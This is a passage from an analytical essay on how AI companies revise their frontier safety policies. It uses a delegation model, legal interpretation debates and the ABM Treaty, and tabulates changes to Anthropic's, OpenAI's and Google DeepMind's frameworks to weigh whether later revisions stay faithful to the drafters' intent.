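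The reasons are also weak. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for minimizing them and clearer operational guidance. These are reasons to rewrite the framework, but they don't explain why tests of fine-tuned models had stopped being useful. An obvious middle course was to keep the tests for models close to a High threshold.

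Reliance counts for little here, since OpenAI had called the framework a living document from the start and few people would have made plans around one kind of test. The change still fails under a rebuttable presumption because OpenAI didn't explain it when it published the new framework. Dropping the tests may have been sensible if, for example, they took weeks and added nothing to what other tests showed, but OpenAI would have had to keep running them until it published that explanation.

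### When a rule beats discretion

The Supreme Court applies the same standard whether an agency tightens a rule or loosens it. A simple model suggests that safety policies should treat tightening and loosening differently. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how any company behaves.

Let $t$ be the right strictness for a safeguard, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the drafters write the policy, they know only that every value is equally likely. Successors later observe $t$ exactly, but commercial pressure makes them prefer $t-b$, where $b$ is the size of their bias. The loss is the square of the difference between the strictness they apply and $t$. Biased successors may want to go below 0, the lightest safeguard that could ever be right.

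If the drafters fix the strictness permanently, their best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is $1/12$, or about 0.083. If they let successors choose it, the successors are always too lax by $b$, and the loss is $b^2$.

The drafters could also set a floor $f$, which successors may exceed but not undercut. Successors choose $t-b$ when that is above the floor, which happens when $t$ is greater than $f+b$. Otherwise they apply the floor itself. The average loss is

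$$L(f)=\int_0^{f+b}(f-t)^2\,dt+\int_{f+b}^{1}b^2\,dt=\frac{f^3+b^3}{3}+b^2(1-f-b).$$

The slope of this expression is $f^2-b^2$, which is zero when $f=b$. The best floor is therefore equal to the bias, and putting it back into the formula gives a loss of

$$b^2-\tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

This holds for $b$ up to 0.5. At that point the floor binds in every case and has become the fixed rule.

With a bias of 0.2, the floor is 0.2 and binds whenever the right strictness is below 0.4. If the right strictness is 0.3, successors would have chosen 0.1, and the floor halves their error. If it is 0.1, the floor makes them slightly too strict. If it is 0.8, they choose 0.6 and the floor has no effect. Across the cases where the floor binds, the right strictness averages 0.2, so the floor is the best single setting for those cases. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the corresponding condition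 for a cap on someone inclined to go too high.

| Successors' bias $b$ | Fixed rule at 0.5 | Free discretion | Best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.2, the drafters would do better to give successors full discretion than to fix the answer. At 0.4 the fixed rule is better, and the two are equal at about 0.29. The floor beats both for any bias between 0 and 0.5, though it improves very little on full discretion when the bias is small.

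The bias matters only relative to the drafters' uncertainty. If they had known that the right strictness lay between 0 and 0.5, the best fixed rule would lose only about 0.021 and would beat discretion at a bias of 0.2. People who disagree about whether to bind successors may therefore agree on every principle and differ only about how far companies weaken the rules they reassess, or how badly the drafters misjudged later models.

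### Where the model comes from

Economists call this a delegation problem. Bengt Holmström described it in work from 1977 and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal, such as the owner of a firm, needs a decision from an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different. The principal can't use payments to correct the agent's incentives and can only limit the agent's options. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved the version in which every state is equally likely. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, credit them with showing that no more elaborate scheme would serve the principal better. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found conditions under which allowing a single unbroken range of choices is still best in more general settings, and showed that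 these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

The version closest to a safety policy is about one person at two times. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies someone who knows he will be tempted to overspend, but who will also learn later how badly he needs the money. A fixed plan would stop him from using what he learns, while complete freedom would let him overspend. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving and, under a condition on how his needs vary, requires nothing else. The paper applies the same reasoning to constitutions that cap government spending. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, later corrected two results about when the best arrangement also makes people waste some of their money, but the correction doesn't affect the numbers above.

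Amador and colleagues also observed that the conflict disappears if an outsider can verify what the person has learned, because the rule can then depend directly on the facts. This is the best argument for making the presumption rebuttable. Drafters need a floor only because outsiders can't see $t$ and must rely on what successors report. When successors can demonstrate that a light safeguard is enough, nobody gains by holding them to a heavier one.

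Under this rule, a provision requires at least what its drafters' purpose calls for given present facts or, if that purpose is unclear, what the stricter plausible reading calls for. A Responsible Scaling Officer could, on her own authority, read a provision as requiring more, but to require less the company would have to amend it and meet the burden of justifying the change. OpenAI would therefore have had to apply the stricter reading of its framework to GPT-5.3-Codex, or justify a change before the release.

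### Limits of the floor

Drafters' own motives may lead them to set the floor too high or too low, but the model leaves a fair amount of room for error. With a bias of 0.2, the ideal floor is 0.2, but any floor from 0 to 0.4 does at least as well as free discretion. Above 0.4, the drafters' mistake does more harm than the successors' bias would have. Drafters also won't know how biased their successors will be. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that one simple limit for everyone can still be best if the principal's losses rise steeply enough as decisions get worse.

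Stricter safeguards aren't always safer. A rule against any outside access to Anthropic's Mythos models, for example, would have kept them from the partners who used them for cyber defence. In the model, too much strictness does as much harm as too little, so the best floor isn't simply the highest possible one. Laussel and Long (2019) concluded that constitutional drafters who don't know which way future politicians will lean should set both a floor and a cap. Commercial pressures mostly push AI companies towards looser safeguards, so the floor is more urgent. But when successors can't tell which of two readings is safer, "raise but never lower" doesn't help them decide, and they should have to justify whichever reading they choose.

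A high floor can also discourage people from gathering information. Successors in the model learn $t$ without effort, but real assessors need months of testing. Ball and Gao point out that an agent with little control over a decision has little to gain from better information. If a company must apply the same safeguard whatever its tests show, its managers will be reluctant to pay for good tests. Letting them rebut the presumption gives them a reason to pay, since good evidence is the only way to get below the floor.

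Real policies also have a few levels, such as High and Critical, rather than a continuous scale. Anesi and Seidmann found that when only a few states are possible, the principal should offer a short list of options and rule out compromises between them. They compare this to judges who tell jurors not to convict on a lesser charge just because they can't agree on the serious one. A policy with three levels of danger might likewise name three sets of safeguards and forbid anything in between. As the number of levels grows, the best arrangement approaches the simple floor.

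This assumes that successors obey the floor. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) note in *Relational Delegation* that a firm's owners can always overrule the employees to whom they have delegated a decision. The drafters of a safety policy usually can't overrule their successors, because they have left or have lost the argument, so someone else has to make successors comply. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, studied governments that keep to a deficit limit only because they fear the penalty for breaking it. When penalties are weak and severe shocks are rare, the government will sometimes break even the best limit. In earlier work they gave the example of France and Germany, which abandoned their fiscal rules in 2003 without using a formal escape clause. A floor that only the company enforces is likely to fail in the same way, when it is hardest to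 keep to.

### Who judges the reasons?

A company that judges its own reasons will nearly always find them good. This objection would defeat the test if the test were only whether the reasons were good, but much of it is easier to check. The airbag rule survived in *State Farm* because the agency had overlooked an option. The justices didn't need to know more about cars than the agency to see this, and they said expressly that they were not overturning its view of the facts. Readers of an AI company's explanation can likewise see whether it admits the change, discusses the obvious alternative and mentions the people who relied on the old provision. OpenAI's change to fine-tuning tests looks weak on these grounds, even to readers who know nothing about fine-tuning.

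Requiring a company to publish its reasons also makes some of them unusable, because it won't want to admit that it changed a policy to avoid losing a contract. It may publish a more respectable reason instead, so the requirement will catch careless changes more reliably than dishonest ones.

Someone outside the launch decision needs to see the evidence to judge whether a stated reason is true and sufficient. At Anthropic this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already request outside review of Risk Reports and could do the same for amendments that loosen the policy. At OpenAI it could be the board's Safety and Security Committee, advised by an outside expert. California's attorney general can already examine the justifications that companies publish under SB 53.

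The reviewer should be able to keep the old provision in force until the company has given an adequate explanation. Courts have this power over agencies, and in *Encino* the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Department of Labor's unexplained reading. A reviewer who can only publish a criticism after the model has been released has much less influence, because the company already has what it wanted.

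Karnofsky's worry about unreasonable reviewers applies here too. Courts limit that danger by refusing to substitute their own judgment for the agency's. A reviewer of safety policies could work under the same restriction, asking only whether the company considered the relevant factors and whether its evidence supports its conclusion. The company could show the reviewer confidential material privately and publish a summary. A reviewer whom the company picks and pays may still be too lenient, which is a reason to have the trust or the board's committee appoint the reviewer.

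The reviewer would also need to know what the provision was for. If the drafters did not record its purpose, successors can describe that purpose in whatever way makes their own reasons look good.

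## Can the drafters' intent be known?

A presumption in favour of the drafters' purpose works only if interpreters can find out what it was. Legal scholars have doubted for decades that they can, partly because laws have so many authors. Paul Brest, an American constitutional lawyer, argued in *The Misconceived Quest for the Original Understanding* (1980) that an interpreter who wants the joint intention of everyone who adopted a constitution has to work out what each of them intended and then count the results like votes. Some supported a clause for opposite reasons, and others accepted it as part of a bargain. Many never thought about the case now in dispute.

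Brest also noted that adopters can have views about how their text should be interpreted. They may have wanted later readers to stick closely to their examples, or to use judgment. An interpreter who ignores those wishes isn't being faithful to the adopters.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle went further in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), calling legislative intent an oxymoron in the subtitle. He relied on the well-known result that people with consistent individual preferences may have no consistent preference as a group when they decide by majority vote. For example, three people at an AI company might each have a consistent ranking of a firm promise to pause, a promise with an escape clause for reckless rivals, and no promise, yet majority votes between each pair of options might not produce a consistent ranking for the group.

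| Drafter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the strongest promise available | Firm promise | Escape clause | No promise |
| Fears being trapped | Escape clause | No promise | Firm promise |
| Thinks an escape clause would mislead readers | No promise | Firm promise | Escape clause |

Two of the three drafters prefer the firm promise to the escape clause, two prefer the escape clause to no promise, and two prefer no promise to the firm one. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option they leave until last will win. The adopted text depends on who set the agenda, so it would be odd to call it what the group wanted.

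Shepsle's argument is about what people prefer, though, and an interpreter mostly needs to know what they understood. The drafter who wanted no promise and lost still knows what the firm promise requires. If all three would have described the adopted sentence the same way, they understood it alike even though they wanted different things. Companies also have fewer people to ask than Congress does, and a chief executive can decide alone.

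Brest's problem is harder to avoid, and it affects Anthropic's RSP. In the first version, Anthropic credited the underlying framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. Anthropic staff wrote the policy itself, and the company's directors had to approve any update. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, had helped METR devise and promote the idea but was not at Anthropic when the company adopted the policy, so he was an original drafter only of the idea.

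The drafters did not all want the same thing. In a footnote to his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that people now give different accounts of what changed, which is consistent with their having had "different understandings of the goals" when Anthropic adopted the original policy. His account differs from the company's, and he thinks both are honest.

### How broadly to describe a purpose

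A single drafter can leave the same uncertainty. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he means to forbid unfairness in general, so he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. He would also admit that one of his examples was wrong if a child convinced him.

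In *The Forum of Principle* (1981), Dworkin applied the distinction to constitutional law. A member of Congress who voted for the equal protection clause in 1866 may have wanted the law to treat people as equals, and may also have believed that segregated schools did so. Historians can establish that the member held both views, but not which of them the clause enacted, because the member may never have chosen between them. Dworkin concluded that the interpreter has to choose and defend the choice on grounds of political principle.

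People can describe the purpose of Anthropic's promise to pause in at least three ways, each with some support from 2023. These descriptions lead to different verdicts on the company's decision to drop the promise.

| Purpose of the promise | Support from 2023 | Was dropping it faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk of catastrophe low | The whole policy is about catastrophic risk | Perhaps, if a lone pause would leave careless developers in front |
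| Stop when safeguards lag behind abilities | The wording of the pause sentence | No |
| Help to bring about regulation | METR's hope that voluntary policies would be practice for binding rules | Depends on whether the promise was still likely to influence lawmakers |

Even the first description is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whose risk the drafters wanted to keep low. If they meant the risk from Anthropic's own models, the company had to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But if they meant the world's overall risk, a pause could defeat the purpose by handing the lead to a careless rival. Version 3.0 moved from the first goal to the second.

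The third description depends on a political forecast. Karnofsky thought in 2026 that lawmakers would more readily require practices companies already followed than ones no company followed. On that view, a promise nobody was going to keep did little to persuade lawmakers. He also accepted that they might take the deletion as proof that safety standards were just talk, though they might equally conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies.

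Dworkin's argument doesn't make every level of generality equally good. A drafter who writes "be fair" leaves the reader far more to decide than one who writes that a president must be at least 35. The pause sentence falls between these. Its trigger is vague because it depends on safety procedures, some of which Anthropic had not yet written, but its consequence is specific. If the drafters had only wanted to keep risk low, they could have promised that and left out the pause.

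This suggests a limit on how broadly successors may describe a purpose. A description is too broad if it would leave the specific words with no function. "Keep risk low" and "help to bring about regulation" are both too broad for the pause sentence, at least as complete accounts of its purpose. The sentence was a rule about stopping, even though either aim may be why somebody wanted it.

### What the 2023 documents show

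The sentence, in bold on the second page of version 1, says that Anthropic's commitment to its system of AI Safety Levels "thus implies that we commit to pause". The company would pause, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to scale up its models outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. The word "implies" slightly supports the view that the pause was a by-product of the system and could be dropped along with it.

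But Anthropic did more than imply it. It promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during the pause. It also set out what staff would do if a test showed that a model was close to the next level and the protections weren't ready. They would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, they would not resume until the company had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. The financial planning makes it unlikely that the company regarded a pause as a figure of speech.

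The drafters had also thought about rivals. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against the tools people already had, such as search engines, so a model might need less protection if dangerous information became more widely available. But the company excluded other developers' language models from this comparison, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that just because those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The footnote is about classifying models and not directly about pausing, but it shows that the drafters had considered and rejected one form of the argument that a careless competitor changes what a careful one should do. Their only exception was the narrow clause for extreme emergencies, which also required Anthropic to consult government authorities.

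The same document contains evidence for both sides on the question of revision. Anthropic expected that its guesses about the highest levels would "bear little resemblance to the final version". It expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test, and hoped that the general system of levels could extend to extremely powerful AI. The drafters therefore seem to have expected the contents to change a lot and the structure to last. Version 3.0 kept the existing ASL-3 protections but stopped using levels to define what future models would need.

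Anthropic described the promise in similar terms to outsiders. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an undated statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. It also presented the pause as partly a means of getting protections built. Staff would have a direct incentive to solve safety problems because doing so would let them resume scaling, and other developers might then compete to be safer.

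METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, explains the general idea and lists five components of a good policy. One is whether the developer is "prepared to pause" until its protections improve. For the most extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

METR also considered what should happen if careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling in some scenarios if it believed the risk from others' continued scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer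 safe.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote a narrower exception than this. It had taken substantial advice from METR, so it probably knew about the broader idea and chose not to use it. The order of publication makes that uncertain, because METR may not have settled its wording until after Anthropic had finished.

Anthropic's 2026 decision would not have met METR's conditions either. METR had described what a developer should do during an emergency, and the company dropped its promise before there was one.

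Even METR's account soon changed. The September 2023 opening, which survives in a forum copy titled *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, calls these policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. In late October, after complaints from readers, METR added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it had never meant them to replace regulation. It also disclosed that its staff disagreed about regulation and pauses. Anyone looking for METR's original intent therefore has to decide whether the September or the October text is better evidence. The October text may state more clearly what METR had thought all along, or it may reflect what METR learned from its critics.

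### What the participants said, then and later

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the policy in public that autumn. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would allow it to continue. Hubinger's reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, said that the conditions were very clear, quoted the bold sentence, and added that the security requirements "could trigger a pause all on their own". Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. His essay from the same period is titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

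After version 3.0, Hubinger explained that he had been answering a narrow complaint and had meant that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He also said his essay's case for such policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, which he now thought very unlikely.

The explanation literally fits Hubinger's words, since a clear rule can still be repealed. It fits the exchange less well, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and an answer about the text alone would have left much of that question unanswered. On the other hand, Hubinger had conceded in the same discussion that the commitment to pause was relatively weak, because Anthropic knew how to meet the security requirements and could always do so with enough time and effort. His 2023 statements are good evidence that he understood the policy to require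 a pause under some conditions, but poor evidence about whether he thought the company could later delete that requirement.

Some outsiders noticed the gap at the time. The post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written while OpenAI's framework was still in beta, called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy "neither strictly requires pausing" nor leads the writer to expect a pause.

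Karnofsky's evidence needs more careful handling because both sides use it. In his 2026 account, the three goals of the early policies were to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that lawmakers could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" and that none of this relied on ironclad commitments. He presented this as his own thinking, not METR's.

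The list matches METR's 2023 post fairly well. METR also hoped that the policies would show developers which protections to prioritise, give the world practice for binding rules, and appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. But METR said the policies would appeal to both groups because developers would halt if they found dangerous abilities and continue if they didn't. People who favoured a moratorium had no reason to support a policy without the halt.

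Karnofsky's list therefore doesn't show that the pause was optional. The drafters could have hoped never to pause and still have meant the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind, just as a landlord can hope to return a deposit and still mean to keep it if the tenant wrecks the flat.

Karnofsky also wrote in 2026 that he had never thought responsible developers should slow down on their own when others wouldn't. This is broader than the 2023 escape clause he had helped METR word, which let a developer continue as a last resort, after it had exhausted the alternatives and admitted the danger. His later version makes that exception close to the general rule. His other writing from the period partly supports him, since he praised the policies for enabling a "much broader consensus around conditional pausing" and expected that consensus to lead to regulation.

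His claim that he always saw the RSP as a first version also has support from the time. In a 2023 discussion he wrote, "I endorse the 'That's a V 1' view", and added that companies often revise their policies faster than industries revise their standards. But the critic he was replying to had described the full view as "That's the V1. We'll raise ambition over time." The comment shows that he expected frequent revision, but not that he or anyone who read the exchange expected a later version to require less.

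### Whose intent, and from which year?

Anthropic had already changed the text before Karnofsky rewrote it. In the second version of the policy, it put the broader escape clause in a footnote to clause 7.1.7, which covers how the company changes the policy. It reasoned that once a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small". Rivals' dangerous models could now be a reason for weaker safeguards, though a year earlier, in 2023, Anthropic had refused to take them into account when judging its own.

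Successors in 2026 who wanted to follow the drafters' intent therefore had to choose between two groups of drafters. The later group's intent has the better claim to govern the company's obligations, because that group amended the policy openly and its text was in force. The earlier group's intent matters more for judging what Anthropic had led people to believe in 2023. Neither group's exception let the company drop the promise merely because it expected careless rivals in the future.

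The second version also contains a rare instruction about interpretation. Where the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic would follow the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive, and try to clarify the wording in the next update. This is the kind of intention Brest meant by adopters' views on interpretation. The drafters wanted whoever held those posts to settle doubtful cases, but didn't say what they should look for. The instruction doesn't help with the pause, because the wording there was fairly clear and the company wanted to change it.

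There are good reasons to trust documents from the time over later recollections that conflict with them. The people who wrote the documents didn't know which reading would become convenient, and memories tend to shift toward what people now believe. The documents are also biased, since Anthropic wanted to impress its readers, but that bias casts more doubt on the company's sincerity than on what its words meant.

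Later testimony deserves more weight when it is awkward for the person giving it. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the old policy as a commitment to keep its own models' risks acceptable "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. This slightly overstates the commitment, because it leaves out the escape clauses, but the admission makes the change harder to defend and agrees with the 2023 footnote about rivals. Karnofsky's recollections favor his own revision, so they need support from documents. The documents support him on regulation and the pace of revision, but not on the pause.

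The evidence is good enough to show that the drafters meant Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and that they did not intend a competitor's carelessness to be a sufficient excuse except in an emergency. They also expected to revise the policy often and hoped for regulation. The evidence is much less clear about what they would have wanted if regulation didn't come and their rivals made no matching promise. They probably disagreed about it, and some of them may not have considered it.

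### The treaty that acquired a second meaning

Governments have had the same kind of dispute over a text with far better records. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article V prohibited both sides from developing, testing or deploying them at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other new weapons that might be based in space.

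In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such weapons after all. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument. The treaty defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which were the technologies of 1972. A separate agreed statement dealt with systems "based on other physical principles" and required the parties to discuss limits on them. Sofaer reasoned that the parties would not have needed this statement if Article V already covered those systems.

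Defenders of the older reading replied that the definition began with any system for countering strategic missiles in flight, so "currently" introduced examples, not a limit. The treaty allowed some fixed defences on land, and the agreed statement stopped either side from deploying new technology in these without further agreement. On this reading, Article V and the agreed statement each served a purpose, and tests in space remained illegal whatever the technology.

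People who had negotiated the treaty were available to ask, but they disagreed. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and John Rhinelander, its legal adviser, rejected the new reading. Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, accepted it. He was by then advising the Reagan administration on arms control, though that doesn't prove that his job changed his mind. Their disagreement shows how little one drafter's recollection can settle when others remember differently.

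The ratification record was more useful. In 1972 the Nixon administration had explained the treaty to the Senate, which approved it by 88 votes to 2. One of the two opponents, James Buckley of New York, objected during the debate that Article V would prohibit developing and testing a space-based laser system. He said this more than a decade before Reagan's programme existed, and he had no reason to help the side that later relied on him. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the records in 1987 and concluded that the Nixon administration had presented the stricter reading and that the Senate had approved the treaty on that basis.

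The evidence alone did not end the dispute. Within days of announcing the broad reading, the administration had said it would keep its programme within the stricter one for the time being, but maintained that it was legally free to do otherwise. Congress then refused to pay for tests that only the broad reading would allow. In 1988, the Senate approved a different arms treaty on the condition that the United States would interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

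President George W. Bush wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited on any reading. In December 2001 he gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Many people thought withdrawing was a serious mistake, but they could argue about missile defence and relations with Russia instead of the meaning of "currently".

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite resembles the withdrawal, and OpenAI's appeal to its "intended meaning" resembles the Reagan administration's new reading in 1985. OpenAI went further than the administration, which never carried out the tests that depended on its new reading, while OpenAI was already using its model. OpenAI's framework also had no equivalent of the Senate hearings, since nobody outside the company had publicly asked it before the dispute what the sentence about internal deployment required.

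### Leaving better evidence

Companies could make these disputes easier to settle with records that take little work to produce. The simplest is a rationale note, a few sentences published with a provision explaining its purpose and its drafters' assumptions. Anthropic has sometimes written them. In version 2.1 of its policy, it explained that it would measure the danger from weapons-related abilities against the resources available in 2023, because the policy was meant to show how much risk the current generations of models were creating. Successors who wanted to compare a new model with an internet already full of capable chatbots would find that the drafters had ruled this out.

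Another note in version 2.1 helps with a later dispute. The threshold for AI research in that version depended on "effective scaling", a measure of how quickly computing power and better methods together improve the leading models. Anthropic published its estimate that computing power for training had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, and that better algorithms and improvements after training contributed further factors of 2.8 and 3. The product is about 35 a year, so two years' progress in one year would mean a factor of roughly 1,000.

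The 2025 note supports the answer Anthropic gave in April 2026, when readers of version 3.0 asked what the company meant by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic chose the more convenient meaning, which was a reason for suspicion, but the note measures growth in the models' effective computing power and doesn't mention researchers' productivity.

Rationale notes are most useful when the drafters admit how unsure they were. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It explained that the trigger had been an attempt "to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. Had the company published that explanation along with the threshold, outsiders would have known from the start that it was provisional, and later drafters would have found it easier to replace.

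Published threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how, and with what resources, would especially help with security rules. Karnofsky recalled that people disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard was supposed to achieve. Some believed it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to a model's weights, while others thought such insiders were outside its scope. The first reading was far more demanding, and Karnofsky thought it unrealistic in the time available. If the drafters had listed the attackers they had in mind and specified whether these included insiders, they would have settled the matter before anyone designed the controls.

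Recorded dissents are less familiar in companies, but Buckley's speech shows their value. Someone who opposes a clause has a reason to spell out what it will require, especially the burdensome parts. If supporters hear this and don't correct it, later interpreters have good evidence that everyone understood the clause the same way. A board could ask any director or senior employee who disagreed with a provision to write a paragraph on what they thought it would force the company to do, and keep it with the minutes.

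All of these records can cause problems. Scalia distrusted the committee reports that accompany American laws, partly because staff and lobbyists could plant sentences in them to influence judges. A safety or product team that lost an argument about a policy's wording could similarly try to reverse the result in the notes. Lawyers may also object that candid notes would help anyone who sues the company. A board can limit the risk of manipulation by approving the notes together with the policy. The legal risk is harder to address, and may mean keeping some notes private and giving them to an outside reviewer, who can check them if a dispute arises.

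Drafters can't write notes that cover every case, but they can at least answer the questions they expect. In 2023, METR had already publicly asked what a careful developer should do if its rivals rushed ahead. If Anthropic's drafters had written a short answer, including what they would want if governments did nothing for three years, their successors would have learned more from it than they have from all the later recollections.

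## Do successors who reassess weaken the rules?

Even good evidence of the drafters' intent won't restrain successors who interpret it to suit themselves. How much this matters depends on how biased they are, which nobody has measured inside an AI company. The published revisions, experiments on legal interpretation and one well-documented engineering failure give some indication.

### What the changelogs record

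The table covers Anthropic's revisions since version 2.0, OpenAI's only completed revision, and the last two revisions of Google DeepMind's equivalent policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. "Looser" means the company has to do less or may act later. The reasons listed are the ones the companies gave.

| Revision | Main changes | Direction | Reason given | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Drops tests fixed in advance and a required safety margin; adds an AI research threshold | Mixed, mostly looser | Fixed methods go out of date | 7 days before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
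| RSP 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 |
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser | Theft matters less than misuse by many users | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 |
| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment and the lower AI research threshold; adds Risk Reports and Roadmaps | Mostly looser | One company can't contain the risk alone | Same month as Claude Opus 4.6 |
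| RSP 3.1, April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; confirms freedom to pause | Clarifying, partly looser | Readers found the wording unclear | About two months before the general release of Mythos |
| RSP 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None in the changelog | More than a month before the general release of Mythos |
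| RSP 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | Closer match to the threat | The month before the general release of Mythos |
| RSP 3.4, July 2026 | Makes the AI research threshold harder to reach; shows full Risk Reports to fewer staff; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed | Threshold hard to apply; some information too sensitive | The month after the general release of Mythos |
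| Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Adds safeguards against misalignment; drops persuasion risks; adds a clause on careless rivals | Mixed | Experience; focus on severe harm | 1 day before o3 |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Makes the AI research threshold vaguer; lets rivals' models affect release decisions | Mostly looser | "Sharpened" definitions | 8 weeks before Gemini 3 Pro |
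| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Adds earlier warning levels and stronger security against misuse | Mostly stricter | Respond before a risk becomes critical | 2 months after Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's RSP shows why some changes are hard to classify as weakening or strengthening the rules. In version 3.1, a model crossed the novel weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current wording makes the threshold easier to reach by requiring only damage comparable to COVID-19, but harder to reach by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

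Several revisions came within days of a model release. Version 2.2 came in the eight days before one. Anthropic released new or upgraded models on six dates in 2025, so a day chosen at random had about a 13% chance of falling in such a window. The timing is weak evidence of pressure, because staff are also likely to notice a policy's faults when they have to apply it to a finished model.

### Counting the changes

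In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured this more systematically, tracing individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and checking whether each later version required more or less. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework's binding text.

The same revisions added 173 commitments. If these count as tightening the rules, weakened commitments make up only about 48% of all changes. Neither percentage measures safety very well, because a new promise to publish a report counts as much as a deleted promise to stop training.

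These are Zhu's counts for the larger revisions at the three companies. The last column gives the share of changes that a reader could not clearly identify from the company's account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Preparedness Framework Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
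| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

Across all the revisions that came with some explanation, companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If a vague mention of the affected area counts as an announcement, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. Companies seem to describe weakenings vaguely more often than they hide them. Zhu doesn't infer a motive, and suggests changelog writers may be keener to mention what they have added.

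The coding has weaknesses. Claude models did the first pass and all the independent checks, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the sample. Zhu, who knew the hypothesis, then settled the disputed cases. Commitments that became stricter in one way and looser in another counted as weaker, though leaving them out only lowers the 75% to 70%.

A larger problem is that nobody knows what share of an unbiased company's changes would loosen its rules. If three quarters of the drafters' mistakes were rules that were too strict, honest successors correcting them would produce Zhu's 75%. Karnofsky thought the first RSP was far too ambitious, and if he was right, a good revision would have loosened it a lot.

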